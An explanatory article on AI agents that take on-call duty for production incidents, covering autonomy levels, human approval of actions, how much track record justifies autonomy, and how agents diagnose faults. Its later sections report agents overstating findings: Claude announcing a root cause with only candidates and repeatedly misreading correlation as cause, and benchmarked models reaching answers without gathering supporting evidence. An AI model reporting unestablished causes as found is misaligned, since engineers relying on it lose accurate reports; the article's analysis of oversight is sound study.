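# AI agents on call for production incidents

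## On-call work and what it means to give an agent the pager

Software companies put engineers on call so that someone can be reached at any hour to deal with failures in production, the live systems that customers use. They need this cover because some customers work while the engineers sleep. McQuaid (2026), in *On-Call and First Responder*, recalls that the duty used to fall to separate operations teams, whose phones rang at night when other people's code failed. The industry eventually put engineers on call for their own code. He reports that this change made GitHub's infrastructure team happier, but that engineers generally hate it. Many companies also employ site reliability engineers (SREs), whose whole job is to keep production working.

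In 2026 AI agents began to take over part of this work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. An on-call agent receives alerts from production and investigates them, and may also be able to act on what it finds. Vendors usually call it an "AI SRE".

### From the alert to the postmortem

Engineers share on-call duty in a rotation, often a week at a time. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability, describes a common setup in which a primary answers first and a secondary handles what the primary misses or takes the less urgent work. Google lets on-call duty fill at most a quarter of a site reliability engineer's time, so a team in one place needs at least eight members to keep both roles filled.

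Production systems constantly produce telemetry (metrics, logs and traces of individual requests), which engineers use to infer what state the system is in. When something in the telemetry looks wrong, monitoring software raises an alert, an automatic signal that there may be a problem. Many alerts can wait until morning, but a page is a message meant to interrupt or wake someone. The word comes from the pager, a device that on-call staff carried and that, as Packt's *Incident Response* explains, made a noise and displayed a phone number to call. Engineers now usually get pages on a phone, but they still talk about holding the pager.

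Whoever answers the page starts with triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. They may escalate the incident, which means passing it to another team or a more senior person. An engineer who keeps the incident checks for a runbook, the written instructions for that kind of failure, and looks for a mitigation. A mitigation is an action that stops the harm to users, such as undoing a release, whether or not it removes the cause. Repair is the separate job of removing the fault and the damage it left, so that the system stays healthy. Companies often track mean time to mitigate (MTTM), the average time from the start of an incident until the harm to users stops. MTTM doesn't measure repair, so a team can have a low MTTM while the same outage keeps recurring.

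After a significant incident, the team writes a postmortem, a review with a full timeline. Good postmortems are blameless, meaning the team examines how the incident was possible rather than who is at fault. Google estimates that the average incident takes six hours of work, including the root-cause analysis, bug fixes and postmortem, and allows at most two incidents in a twelve-hour shift.

Most of the work in those six hours can wait until morning, but mitigation has to start immediately. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so an engineer who takes 15 minutes to get to a laptop has already missed the target. Google typically gives engineers five minutes to answer a page for user-facing services and thirty for less urgent systems.

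The stress of hurrying makes people fall back on habit, which is quick but often wrong. Google gives the example of an alert that fires for the fourth time in a week. Somebody else's system caused the previous three, so the engineer on call is strongly tempted to assume it caused this one too. Google's advice to think slowly and test assumptions is good, but it is hard to follow with only 13 minutes to act.

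### The checkout that fails at 03:00

Suppose a configuration change goes live at an online shop at 02:40. At 03:00, the share of failed checkouts climbs from its usual 0.1% to 4%, and the on-call engineer's phone rings.

The true cause is an exhausted pool of database connections. Opening a connection takes time, so the checkout service keeps a fixed number open and assigns one to each request until the request finishes. When every connection is in use, new requests have to wait, and some wait so long that they fail. The engineer doesn't know this yet and can see only that the error rate rose twenty minutes after a change went live.

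Three actions suggest themselves:

- **Restart the checkout service.** This drops all the borrowed connections, so errors probably fall at once. They come back when the pool drains again, and the restart may have wiped out the evidence of which requests were holding the connections.
- **Roll back the configuration change.** The timing makes it the obvious suspect. But a rollback often restarts the service too, so it can appear to work even if the change was innocent.
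- **Raise the pool limit.** If requests are holding connections for too long, a bigger pool fills up as well. The extra connections land on the database, which has a limit of its own and may serve other parts of the shop.

Any of these might bring the error rate down for an hour, which is why they are tempting.

An agent doesn't get tired, but it only partly avoids the tendency to blame the most obvious cause. Cognition sells an on-call version of its coding agent, Devin. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Cognition engineers Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concede that agents still stop at the first plausible cause. Their rule is that a recent deployment is "a lead to investigate, not a causal explanation."

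A recent change is often a good lead, though. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, describes a demonstration much like the checkout case. A rise in server errors set off an alarm. AWS's agent tested one hypothesis after another and within four minutes found that a recent code deployment was making the database refuse writes. It then posted the change to the team's Slack channel, with a choice between rolling it back and adding database capacity. Here the recent change was to blame, unlike in the checkout case, but the two incidents look much the same when the alarm goes off.

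### Three powers in one pager

A human engineer who holds the pager receives the alert first, can change production, and decides whether to wake anyone else. When one person held all three powers, there was little need to distinguish them. The distinction matters for agents because a product may have one power without the others.

Google's AI Alert only receives alerts. *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's own systems by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, explains that it intercepts an alert before any person sees it, spends about two minutes gathering recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and attaches the results with links to the evidence. It is read-only. On the checkout night, the engineer would still get up, a couple of minutes later, but would have the configuration change and perhaps the full connection pool on the screen. The engineer could ignore the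 agent's lead if it were wrong.

AWS's agent also starts work by itself when an alert arrives, but it can change production only with a person's consent. AWS's change log, *What's new*, dates the agent's first actions that create or modify resources to 25 August 2026, and AWS shipped them switched off. Once a customer turns them on, the agent proposes the exact operation and the steps to undo it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve." (The company has since renamed the product from DevOps Agent to Ops Agent.) Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* describes an outside test in which the agent fixed a network route and every write needed approval each time. So the agent could have a plan ready for the shop's engineer, but the engineer would still have to wake up to approve it.

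Conversely, Google's engineers have a command-line assistant that can change production, but it does so when an engineer already at the keyboard asks. It can start certain mitigations, such as draining traffic away from a site, after an automatic safety check.

The power to decide who gets woken is the easiest one to give an agent without noticing. Nawaz Dhandala, head of the monitoring company OneUptime, describes a mild form in DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026): the agent investigates while the engineer sleeps, writes a fix, and only then pages the engineer to review it. The engineer is always paged, but the timing depends on how quickly the agent works. At Property Finder, an AWS customer, going from alert through root cause, ticket and page to a proposed fix takes 14 minutes. That is a large improvement, since the company says detection alone used to take two to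 three days. But a service with a 99.99% target is allowed only about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter, and a page that waited for the end of such a chain would arrive after all of it had been used.

Reducto, a customer of Cognition, has gone further. Rachleff and colleagues report that Devin handles most of Reducto's engineering alerts first and often deals with medium-severity problems before it pages anyone. Reducto's technology chief says its engineers mostly no longer get paged. NeuBird, a start-up, announced a product called Incident Command in December. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Stevens (2026) reports that the product puts the agent in charge of the incident and brings people in when it needs their judgment, although the security patches it rolls out still go through the customer's approvals. The agent thus has considerable control over who gets paged,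 but less freedom to make changes. The account is based on an interview with NeuBird's president, so it describes what the company intends more than what customers have seen.

Google's AI Operator has all three powers, within limits. It responds first to alerts, mitigates minor incidents alone, asks a person to approve critical operations, and escalates when it can't find the cause or the case falls outside its limits. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade such permissions on a scale of autonomy levels. Under such an arrangement, someone has to decide in advance whether a 4% checkout failure rate counts as minor. If it does, the agent doesn't wake the engineer, and nobody sees a mistaken restart at 03:05 until morning.

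### Scripts, assistants and coding agents

Companies automated some on-call work long before language models. A script that restarts a server whenever its memory fills up gets the signal first and changes production without waking anyone, but it doesn't investigate. In Google's podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria starts his explanation of agents with fixed algorithms, whose every operation a person could work through with pen and paper. A restart script is one of these. It would restart the checkout service at 03:00 and again each time the pool was exhausted, without ever checking the pool. An on-call agent might check it, but might also do something nobody had foreseen.

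A chat assistant can investigate just as well as an on-call agent, but a person has to start it. The same product can serve in both roles. AWS describes how engineers at Zenchef, which makes restaurant software, used AWS's on-call agent as an assistant during a company hackathon. No alert had fired and monitoring showed nothing significant, but the engineers pasted in a customer's problem, and the agent traced the fault to a misconfigured permission in 20 to 30 minutes.

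The distinction between an on-call agent and a coding agent is less clear. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), from the foundation that looks after much of the open-source software behind cloud services, says companies shopping for an AI SRE probably have most of one already, since coding agents like Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can investigate production. Rachleff and colleagues agree that a very good coding agent is enough, given the right context, tools and workflows. The difference is in the setup around the model. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop gets its context from the engineer and uses the engineer's credentials, so if those give access to production, it can make changes there without anyone having decided that it should. An on-call agent has to work at 03:00 with nobody there, so the company must decide beforehand what it may read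 and change.

In either case, the model only writes requests, such as one for the number of database connections in use since 02:30. Other software carries them out and returns the results. AWS offers ready-made connections to monitoring tools, code repositories and ticketing systems. It also offers webhooks, which let other programs notify the agent of events. Other systems can be connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Budichenko defines in *AI Agents for Incident Response* as an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. The customer sets access roles that limit what the agent can reach.

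### How far companies had gone by December 2026

On-call agents were by then ordinary commercial products. AWS's agent left preview at the end of March, when Western Governors University was already using it in production and T-Mobile was still piloting it. Cognition made Devin Oncall generally available on 15 October, citing a perfect score on a repair benchmark. The company says the agent handles thousands of production alerts a day. Honeycomb (2026), which makes monitoring tools, announced its agents on 3 November and stressed that they act only within set limits.

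Companies have been slower to let agents act alone. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reported on 1 December from AWS's annual re:Invent conference, Wheatley (2026) found that most businesses still have a person review an agent's critical decisions, even though many users feel that this defeats the purpose of automation. He was writing about business agents of every kind, but the conference's sessions on reliability suggest the same pattern. One workshop listed in Bhat (2026), *The re:Invent 2026 Attendee Guide*, taught engineers to build an agent that applies fixes because "most AI agents stop at the root cause report." Budichenko says that 62% of organizations are starting to implement AI and 49% are running pilots, but he gives no source for either number. His diagram of an investigation is more useful, with robots beside the early steps and a question mark after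 "Fix".

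## Levels of autonomy and how an agent earns the next one

Google grades its agents' permissions on five autonomy levels, from L0 to L4. Each level specifies whether a person or the agent does each of four jobs: investigating the alert, approving an action, carrying it out, and planning further steps if the first action isn't enough. Papapanagiotou and colleagues label the approval job "mitigate" in their table, but their prose makes clear that it refers to who approves the action.

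| Level | Investigates | Approves | Acts | Plans further steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | person | person | person | person |
| L1, assisted | agent | person | person | person |
| L2, partial autonomy | agent | person | agent | person |
| L3, high autonomy | agent | agent | agent | person |
| L4, full autonomy | agent | agent | agent | agent |

### The checkout night at each level

At L0 the shop's engineer gets the page at 03:00 and does everything by hand, from reading the dashboards to typing the restart command.

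At L1, the agent investigates before the engineer opens a laptop, as Google's AI Alert does, and may suggest a likely cause. The engineer still chooses and performs the action. Google compared incidents with and without such a suggestion and found that it reduced MTTM by a modest 10%.

At L2 the agent also prepares the action and carries it out once a person agrees. Google Cloud describes a case where Gemini, Google's model, recommends restarting a task, fills in the details from the alert, and waits until the engineer types "SGTM [sounds good to me], execute the restart." The shop's engineer would see something similar, perhaps with only one of the three tempting actions on the screen.

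At L3 the agent restarts the checkout service itself, if someone has authorized it in advance to do so when the pool is full. Errors fall at 03:04, and the engineer finds a notification in the morning. Google restricts L3 to bounded actions in well-defined scenarios. If the pool fills up again at 04:00 and a second restart isn't enough, a person has to take over.

An L4 agent would carry on until the shop was stable. It would see the connection pool filling, look for the requests that hold on to connections, try a different mitigation, and undo anything that made matters worse.

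### Why acting without approval is the hard step

A company more or less reaches L1 once it has tools that investigate and engineers who use them. For L2 it also needs confidence that the agent proposes the right action, and a safe way for the agent to carry it out. The obstacle between L3 and L4 is the agent's skill at managing a changing situation over many steps.

An agent needs no new skill to move from L2 to L3. It performs the same restart with the same tools, but no engineer is there to refuse it, so a bad plan that would have wasted a few minutes of an engineer's reading time at L2 now reaches customers. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents in network and IT operations, describes the engineering burden as shifting from answer quality to evidence, restricted action, rollback and audit. Google asks for much more rigour at this step than at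 earlier ones, in proportion to the risk.

Google wants to take the step anyway because it expects its developers to produce up to four times as much code and wants to hold operating costs steady. That is difficult if someone has to be awake for every mitigation. It treats L2 both as a temporary stage for building trust and as the level to return to when a safety check fails.

A possible halfway stage is to let the agent act alone and have a person review its actions afterwards. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), which describes agents that fix network faults at Microsoft Azure, places this "monitored" level directly after advice and pre-approved action, which are much like L1 and L2. It gives the company a record of how the agent behaves without approval while someone is still checking. A wrong restart would still affect customers before the review, so this makes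 sense mainly for actions that are easy to undo.

Darin Pope, who co-hosts DevOps Paradox, has a simpler ladder:

1. Alert a human.
2. Restart or roll back on a known pattern.
3. Investigate and hand over a probable root cause.
4. Propose a code fix that a human approves.
5. Fix and ship with no human involved.

Pope ranks the work by how much understanding it takes, while Google ranks it by how much a person has handed over to the machine. That is why, on Pope's scale, the machine acts on the second rung and investigates only on the third. A restart script, for example, is on the second rung and needs neither approval nor understanding.

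Pope doubts that the last level will be possible in the next few years. He says an agent that hits a crash caused by a missing value may add a check for it without investigating why the value was missing. This is a fair worry about code repair, but it is a weak argument against L3, where Google's agents choose from mitigations such as moving traffic or adding capacity. Dhandala, Pope's guest, would let agents ship fixes alone in a test environment but still require a person in production.

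### AI Operator at two levels

On this scale, AI Operator's limits put it at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. Google may have changed those limits since it published its paper, which Devineni dates to 28 May 2026 in *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint*.

AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents, and tests hypotheses until it settles on a cause. It then selects a mitigation, gets approval if the operation is critical, acts, and waits for a set period. If the alert clears, the agent stops. Otherwise it investigates again and looks for a different mitigation.

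Google defines trying another mitigation after the first one fails as part of L4, so AI Operator doesn't fit neatly on the scale even for minor incidents. The rule for stopping is also weak, because on the checkout night a restart would clear the alert and end the loop without fixing the cause.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't publish its success rate. They do explain in some detail how Google decides whether an agent is ready for more autonomy.

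### How Google measures readiness

An agent moves up from L2 only for specific scenarios, and only after sustained, statistically significant success on incidents for which human experts have verified the right answer. Getting enough verified answers is a large part of the work. A system called IRM-Analyzer builds a timeline of what engineers did in past incidents from chat messages, notes and typed commands.

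Google sorts the resulting data by quality into gold, silver and bronze. Human experts verify the gold labels. Programs produce the silver labels, which Google calibrates against the gold ones and holds to a minimum quality. Simple automatic rules produce the bronze labels.

If an incident is labeled with the wrong mitigation, an agent can be marked correct for proposing it. For example, a bronze label might give "roll back" as the answer to the checkout incident because a rollback was the last thing somebody typed, and an agent that proposed a rollback would then score a success. Google therefore keeps drawing a varied sample of incidents for people to review, and uses it to estimate the agent's true precision, which is the share of its proposed mitigations that are correct rather than the share that match the labels.

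Every night, Google tests its agents on a rolling set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether a new release may go out. A language model grades the reasoning, the course of the investigation and the use of tools, but ordinary software checks the final action. The action must match the gold answer exactly, including details such as the binary and its version, so an agent that vaguely suggests a rollback gets no credit.

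Exact matching penalizes an agent that finds a different action which would also have worked. It may also reward an agent for a poor action, because much of the gold data comes from on-call engineers and records what stopped the harm, which may not be what should have been done. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests a description of what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This takes little effort, so Google can collect many labels. If the shop's engineer restarted the checkout service and errors fell, "restart" would probably become the gold answer, and an agent that restarted it next time would get full marks.

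### Three hundred clean incidents

Even with perfect labels, somebody has to decide how many successes are enough. Suppose that an agent gets a share *p* of incidents wrong, and that the incidents are independent of each other. The chance that it handles *n* in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An error rate becomes implausible, at 95% confidence, once that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

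For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* incidents without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

An agent needs about 300 clean incidents to show that the rate is under 1%, which takes five years for a fault that occurs 60 times a year. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the exact formula to approvals of AI agents' actions, and the table combines the paper's figures with the 1% case.

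| Error rate to rule out | Clean incidents needed | Time for a fault seen 60 times a year | Time for a fault seen 10 times a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 year | 6 days |
| 2% | 149 | 2.5 years | 15 days |
| 1% | 299 | 5 years | 30 days |
| 0.5% | 598 | 10 years | 60 days |

Taneja and Weber argue against the common rule of thumb of ten clean approvals, which leaves an error rate of up to 25.9% possible. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, part of the documentation for its on-call agent, recommends watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the triggers where the team always approves. For a fault that occurs 60 times a year, that period would include about two to five incidents, even fewer than the rule of thumb requires. Five clean approvals rule out only error rates above 45%.

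A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would need about 475 incidents, or eight years, to show an error rate under 1%. A company that resets the count to zero after every rejected proposal waits even longer. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a true error rate of 2% needs an average of 965 proposals to get 149 approvals in a row.

The record can also overstate the agent's reliability. Incidents on the same service resemble each other, so 300 successes may be much weaker evidence than 300 independent ones would be. At L2 a person approved every action, but the company needs to know how often the agent errs without that person. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work this out from the record alone, and it gets harder if people approve carelessly. Even if the agent errs only 1% of the time, on a fault that occurs 60 times a year it has a 45% chance of making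 at least one mistake during the year.

An agent can earn autonomy through a track record only on faults that are frequent and similar. Google says it is targeting routine incidents, such as local capacity shortages and known kinds of task failure that pass quickly. Malik reports that Azure's agents resolve more than 90% of incidents without human help, but this applies to well-understood failures in a very large network. A shop that has run out of database connections twice has too few incidents to build a comparable record.

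At the other extreme, the company should probably have repaired a fault that occurs ten times a day, or left it to a script. Google's companion post to the paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues advises against replacing ordinary automation that already works. An agent can therefore earn L3 on its record only for a fairly narrow range of faults that are too varied for a script but similar enough to count together.

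### What past incidents and simulated faults can add

A company that doesn't have enough live incidents can test the agent on old ones, as Google does every night. This is a good way to find agents that aren't ready. But a recording of the checkout incident doesn't change in response to a restart, so the company can check whether the agent would have proposed what the engineer did but can't learn what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

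Engineers can repeat a simulated fault often enough to get a good estimate of an agent's error rate on it. For example, they could exhaust the connection pool in a test copy of the shop 300 times and see whether the agent's action works. The estimate would apply only to that simulated fault, with that test traffic and no other team changing things at the same time. Devin Oncall's perfect benchmark score came from SREGym, which recreates faults from real incidents. Yet Rachleff and colleagues report that at one customer, AngelList, it handled 50% of incidents from start to finish. These figures measure different things, and Devin may have been right to hand some of the other half to engineers, but AngelList clearly couldn't have used the benchmark score to predict how many pages to expect. Many teams can't run such tests properly. Pope points out that some have no test environment, or have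 one that takes three hours to start.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much credit evidence from one setting should get in another, using self-driving vehicles. In its example, a vehicle has driven through the winter without a failure and is about to drive in summer, and its assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The researchers calculate the lowest confidence in the vehicle's safety that fits everything the assessors have stated, rather than choosing one set of prior beliefs. On this cautious basis, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only about 120 summer ones, and eventually more winter driving adds almost nothing.

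The exact exchange rate doesn't apply to on-call agents, but the problem does, and it is arguably worse because the agent itself changes too. A five-year record would probably cover several underlying models, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an earlier study of autonomous vehicles, explains how strong evidence of safety from a system's design can reduce the amount of testing needed. When the required reliability is very high, demonstrating it through failure-free operation alone can take an infeasible amount of testing. For the shop, such design evidence might be a hard limit that lets the agent restart only one server at a time. The limit wouldn't improve the agent's diagnosis, but the shop could tolerate more mistakes.

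### Does the agent have a level at all?

How much autonomy is safe arguably depends on the kind of fault and the timing, rather than on the agent alone. The same agent can be safe to leave alone with a stuck task on a quiet night and unsafe with that task during a sale.

Practice mostly supports this. AI Operator has two levels of autonomy at once. Malik's system promotes agents on measures such as success rate, rollback frequency and how often engineers override them. If an agent fails too often in one category of incident, the system demotes it for that category only. Microsoft lets customers choose between review and autonomous mode for each response plan. The appropriate level also depends on timing. Draining traffic from a site can be harmless on an ordinary day but dangerous at a regional peak. Google's control layer can lower an agent's level during an incident.

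How much autonomy an agent should get depends at least as much on the action as on the fault. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. A company could reasonably accept a 5% error rate for adding a server but refuse to let an agent delete data at any error rate. Taneja and Weber's system always requires approval for 13 of its 33 classes of action, including deployments and destructive commands, however good the record. Malik's agents act unnecessarily in up to 5% of cases, but Malik reports no customer-visible harm from this and credits the safety limits.

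Choosing a tolerable error rate is therefore a business decision as well as a statistical one. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines allowed autonomy as the accountability an organization is willing to assume, which is different from what the agent can do. But a company can assume that accountability without noticing. In an earlier version of Microsoft's *Run modes*, incident response plans started in review mode. They now default to autonomous mode, even though Microsoft still recommends review for production incidents. A team that accepts the default may give its agent something close to L3 before the agent has handled any incidents.

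It makes sense to grant an agent autonomy separately for each kind of fault but to be able to withdraw it for all of them together, because a model upgrade can make the agent worse at every kind. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task but withdraws it automatically if results on replayed tests get worse, for example after an upgrade. Malik's system can drop to advice only in all categories when the overall failure rate jumps.

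Granting autonomy by kind of fault depends on the agent identifying the fault correctly. Suppose the shop's agent has earned L3 for bad configuration changes, and at 03:02 it wrongly blames the change from 02:40 for a connection pool problem. It will roll the change back without asking anyone, even though it earned that permission on a different kind of fault. A company can reduce this risk by tying permission to facts available before the diagnosis, such as which alert fired or how many customers are affected, but the agent still has to find the right cause to choose the right action.

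## How an agent gets from an alert to a probable cause

An on-call agent investigates in much the same order as an engineer. It gathers context, forms several hypotheses, queries the telemetry to rule some of them out, and posts the remaining ones with the evidence. Agents already gather context much faster than people do, but they are less reliable at ruling out hypotheses. An agent that does this badly can post a wrong cause within minutes, along with a graph that makes it look convincing.

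### Ruling out explanations on the checkout night

When the alert arrives at 03:00, the shop's agent needs information about what changed recently, which services depend on each other, and how the team dealt with similar incidents. This is usually too much to read at once. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the on-call agent of the team that runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The team has 107 "skills", each a playbook for one situation, and the agent sees only an index of them until a ticket matches one. Somarouthu says that putting every runbook in the prompt stops working at about the tenth, because the context fills up with instructions for alarms that didn't fire.

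Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *Claude on call* an agent that responds first when the systems that build and test the company's code fail. A coordinating agent starts a separate subagent for each dependency and each data source, such as the logs or the code repository, and then combines their reports.

The agent also needs rival hypotheses, and each one has to predict something that the others don't, or no query can separate them. On the checkout night it might test four:

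| Hypothesis | What should be true if it is right | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| The change at 02:40 broke the checkout | Nothing was unusual before 02:40 | The number of connections in use began climbing at 02:25 |
| A rush of shoppers is overloading the service | More checkouts than usual are starting | The number is normal for the hour |
| The database is failing | Other services that use it report errors too | They are healthy |
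| The connection pool is full | Failed requests timed out while waiting for a connection | They did |

The pool began to fill fifteen minutes before the configuration change went live, so the change can't have started the problem. An agent that looked only at the error rate would have missed this, because the errors began after the change.

Somarouthu gives a real example of such a test. An alarm on a new AI model looked like a capacity shortage affecting the whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the team's isolated groups of servers. (Somarouthu also says the other groups had no errors, which leaves 3.5% unexplained.) A general shortage should have affected all the groups. The remaining hypothesis was that the groups had uneven quotas, and checking it exposed a bug in another system that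 Kiro depends on. An engineer could have done the same work, but probably not during an incident on a weekend night.

The engineer should be able to check the agent's finding without repeating the investigation. Kiro's agent links every claim it posts to the query behind it. The shop's agent could post that the pool is full, that it started filling at 02:25, and that the change at 02:40 is therefore an unlikely cause, with a link for each. It should also report that it hasn't yet found why requests are holding their connections for so long.

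When a question is still ambiguous after the agent has run all its queries, the Kiro team puts it to models from three providers and treats disagreement as a sign that the agent needs more evidence. This is sensible, but agreement is less informative, because three models given the same misleading graph may well make the same mistake.

### How much of the cause is enough

A symptom is what users or monitoring tools notice, such as the rise in failed checkouts. A correlated change is anything that changed at about the same time, such as the configuration at 02:40. A cause is something without which the failure wouldn't have happened. The full connection pool is a cause, but so is whatever made requests hold on to their connections, which none of the four queries has revealed. An investigation can correctly identify one cause without finding what led to it.

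Mitigating an incident may require much less information than finding its cause. If checkouts fail in only one of the shop's two data centers, the engineer can send shoppers to the other one without knowing anything about connection pools.

Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, takes a similarly practical view of recent changes in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference in March 2026. Anthropic keeps a curated record of major changes across the company, and Claude can search it very quickly for changes around the start of an incident. But Palcuie has to stop Claude from announcing that it has found the root cause when it has found perhaps three candidates. If one of them is easy to roll back, he would roll it back anyway and see whether the errors fall. A drop in errors wouldn't prove that the change was to blame, as the checkout night shows, but customers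 would have a working service while someone kept investigating.

Google's Investigation Dashboards collect the evidence for an incident on one screen and separate finding correlations from finding the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe four capabilities of the software, from easiest to hardest: detecting anomalies in the telemetry, checking which of them correlate with the alert, judging which are worth investigating, and determining whether a suspicious rollout or shift in capacity caused the incident.

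An agent may stop short of the cause and still be useful. Somarouthu's main example begins at 02:33 on a Sunday, when responses from one of the models Kiro uses started stalling partway through. The agent measured the problem, worked out that it was affecting customers, and ruled out the competing explanations it had considered. It concluded that the cause was either a production bug or capacity scaling. These may need to be handled differently, but the agent had reduced the problem to a choice the engineer could make by typing one sentence.

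### What the response times measure

The published results from Google, Anthropic and the Kiro team use several different clocks.

| System | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Alert | about 2 minutes | Time allowed for gathering context before a person sees the alert |
| Google's AI hypotheses | 10% lower MTTM | Time until users stop being harmed, in an A/B test |
| Google's Investigation Dashboards | about 44% lower MTTM | Time until users stop being harmed, for supported incidents |
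| Anthropic's build and test agent | median of 14 minutes | Time from the opening of an incident to the first analysis |
| Kiro's agent | 13 minutes 35 seconds | Time from alarm to posted diagnosis, in one incident |

Anthropic and the Kiro team both report how quickly their agents post a first finding. In Anthropic's fastest cases, Claude identifies the root cause in its first report, within four minutes. Claude also wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. But neither company says how often these first findings are right. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is sometimes wrong at first, and its engineers then steer the investigation in the shared chat channel. The Kiro team's figure comes from one incident it chose to write about, so it doesn't show how the agent usually performs.

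Google's MTTM figures are more informative, because a hypothesis that misled engineers would make them worse. The 10% figure is better supported, because it comes from an A/B test of incidents with and without the AI's hypothesis. If the average incident took an hour to mitigate, a 10% reduction would save about six minutes.

The dashboards would save about 26 minutes of that hour, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe a comparable test for them. The figure also covers only supported incidents. The dashboards draw on more than a hundred automated checks that product teams built for their own systems, probably for faults they already understood. Engineers can also run a playbook's remedies directly from the dashboard, so part of the saving may come from applying remedies faster rather than from better diagnosis.

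Google also says that machine learning nearly tripled the number of anomalies found, an increase of 195%. The extra anomalies help only if they are relevant, because the on-call engineer has to rule out the rest. This may be why the dashboards also indicate which ones are worth investigating.

### Two lines that rise together

Palcuie illustrates the typical error with a failure that he says happens quite often at Anthropic. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process the whole prompt again for every token. If the cache breaks, they have to reprocess many prompts, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside.

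On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later the two fall together. Whenever he asks Claude to explain one of these graphs, it answers that request volume increased and Anthropic needs more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times.

Claude's answer is partly right, since the servers are short of computing power, but they are short because the cache broke. Adding servers might reduce the errors, at considerable expense, but it wouldn't fix the cache. Querying the traffic that enters Anthropic's systems could separate the two explanations, because that traffic would rise if customers were sending more requests but stay about the same if the servers were repeating old work.

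Palcuie can add a warning about the cache to Claude's instructions, and he says this works for that situation, but he expects Claude to keep confusing correlation with cause in "the other 99 situations." He also worries that a new colleague would believe Claude when it does. For these reasons, he told the audience he didn't trust language models with incident response, though he expected them to improve.

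He has also seen Claude reach a conclusion that he would have missed. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. It found the failure in the code that processes images, then noticed that this code had been live for weeks without trouble, which made a recent release an unlikely explanation. The failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts, all of which had started sending them that night. Claude then checked when the accounts were created and found about 4,000 from the same period with the same email pattern, most of which had never sent a request. It told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. He says he would have filed a bug for another team instead of paging the people who deal with account abuse.

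Palcuie's explanation is that Claude is superhuman at observing a system and much weaker at working out what the observations mean. That seems right, but the fraud case also had unusually good evidence. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for 200 accounts to start sending exactly 22 images on the same night, whereas two lines rising together on a graph can have many explanations. Claude also kept asking new questions of the data in the fraud case, while in the cache case it explained the graph it already had.

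His colleague Sachin Malhotra, who built the agent for Anthropic's build and test systems, is much more satisfied with it. One evening, 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning, and wrote that it was safe to turn the flag off again. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Here the correlated change was the cause, and turning the flag off was a quick way to test that. A mistake would also have done less harm than in Palcuie's job, because a failure of the build system delays Anthropic's engineers but doesn't stop customers from using Claude.

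### Right answers without the evidence

Stories like these can't show how often agents name a cause they haven't established. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure this. The researchers injected faults into two demonstration systems, a shop with 11 services and a train-ticket site with 41, and recorded what diagnostic tools returned during each failure. Every agent had the same recorded evidence available and chose its own queries. The benchmark has 754 cases and 57 kinds of fault. One is database connection exhaustion, the fault from the checkout night, which is in a category the researchers rate as easy.

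An answer is correct if it names both the faulty component and the kind of fault. Each case also lists about three facts that would justify the diagnosis and allows for different ways of finding them.

Eleven models averaged 59% correct on the shop and 49% on the ticket site. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 68% on both, but in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket-site cases, nearly half of its correct answers, it had not collected all the supporting evidence.

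This could mean that the researchers' list of evidence was too strict, so they examined a random sample of 100 such investigations from three models. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at an informative error message or event without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it had guessed between causes that its evidence couldn't distinguish. In the remaining 5, it had established the cause in a valid way that the list didn't include.

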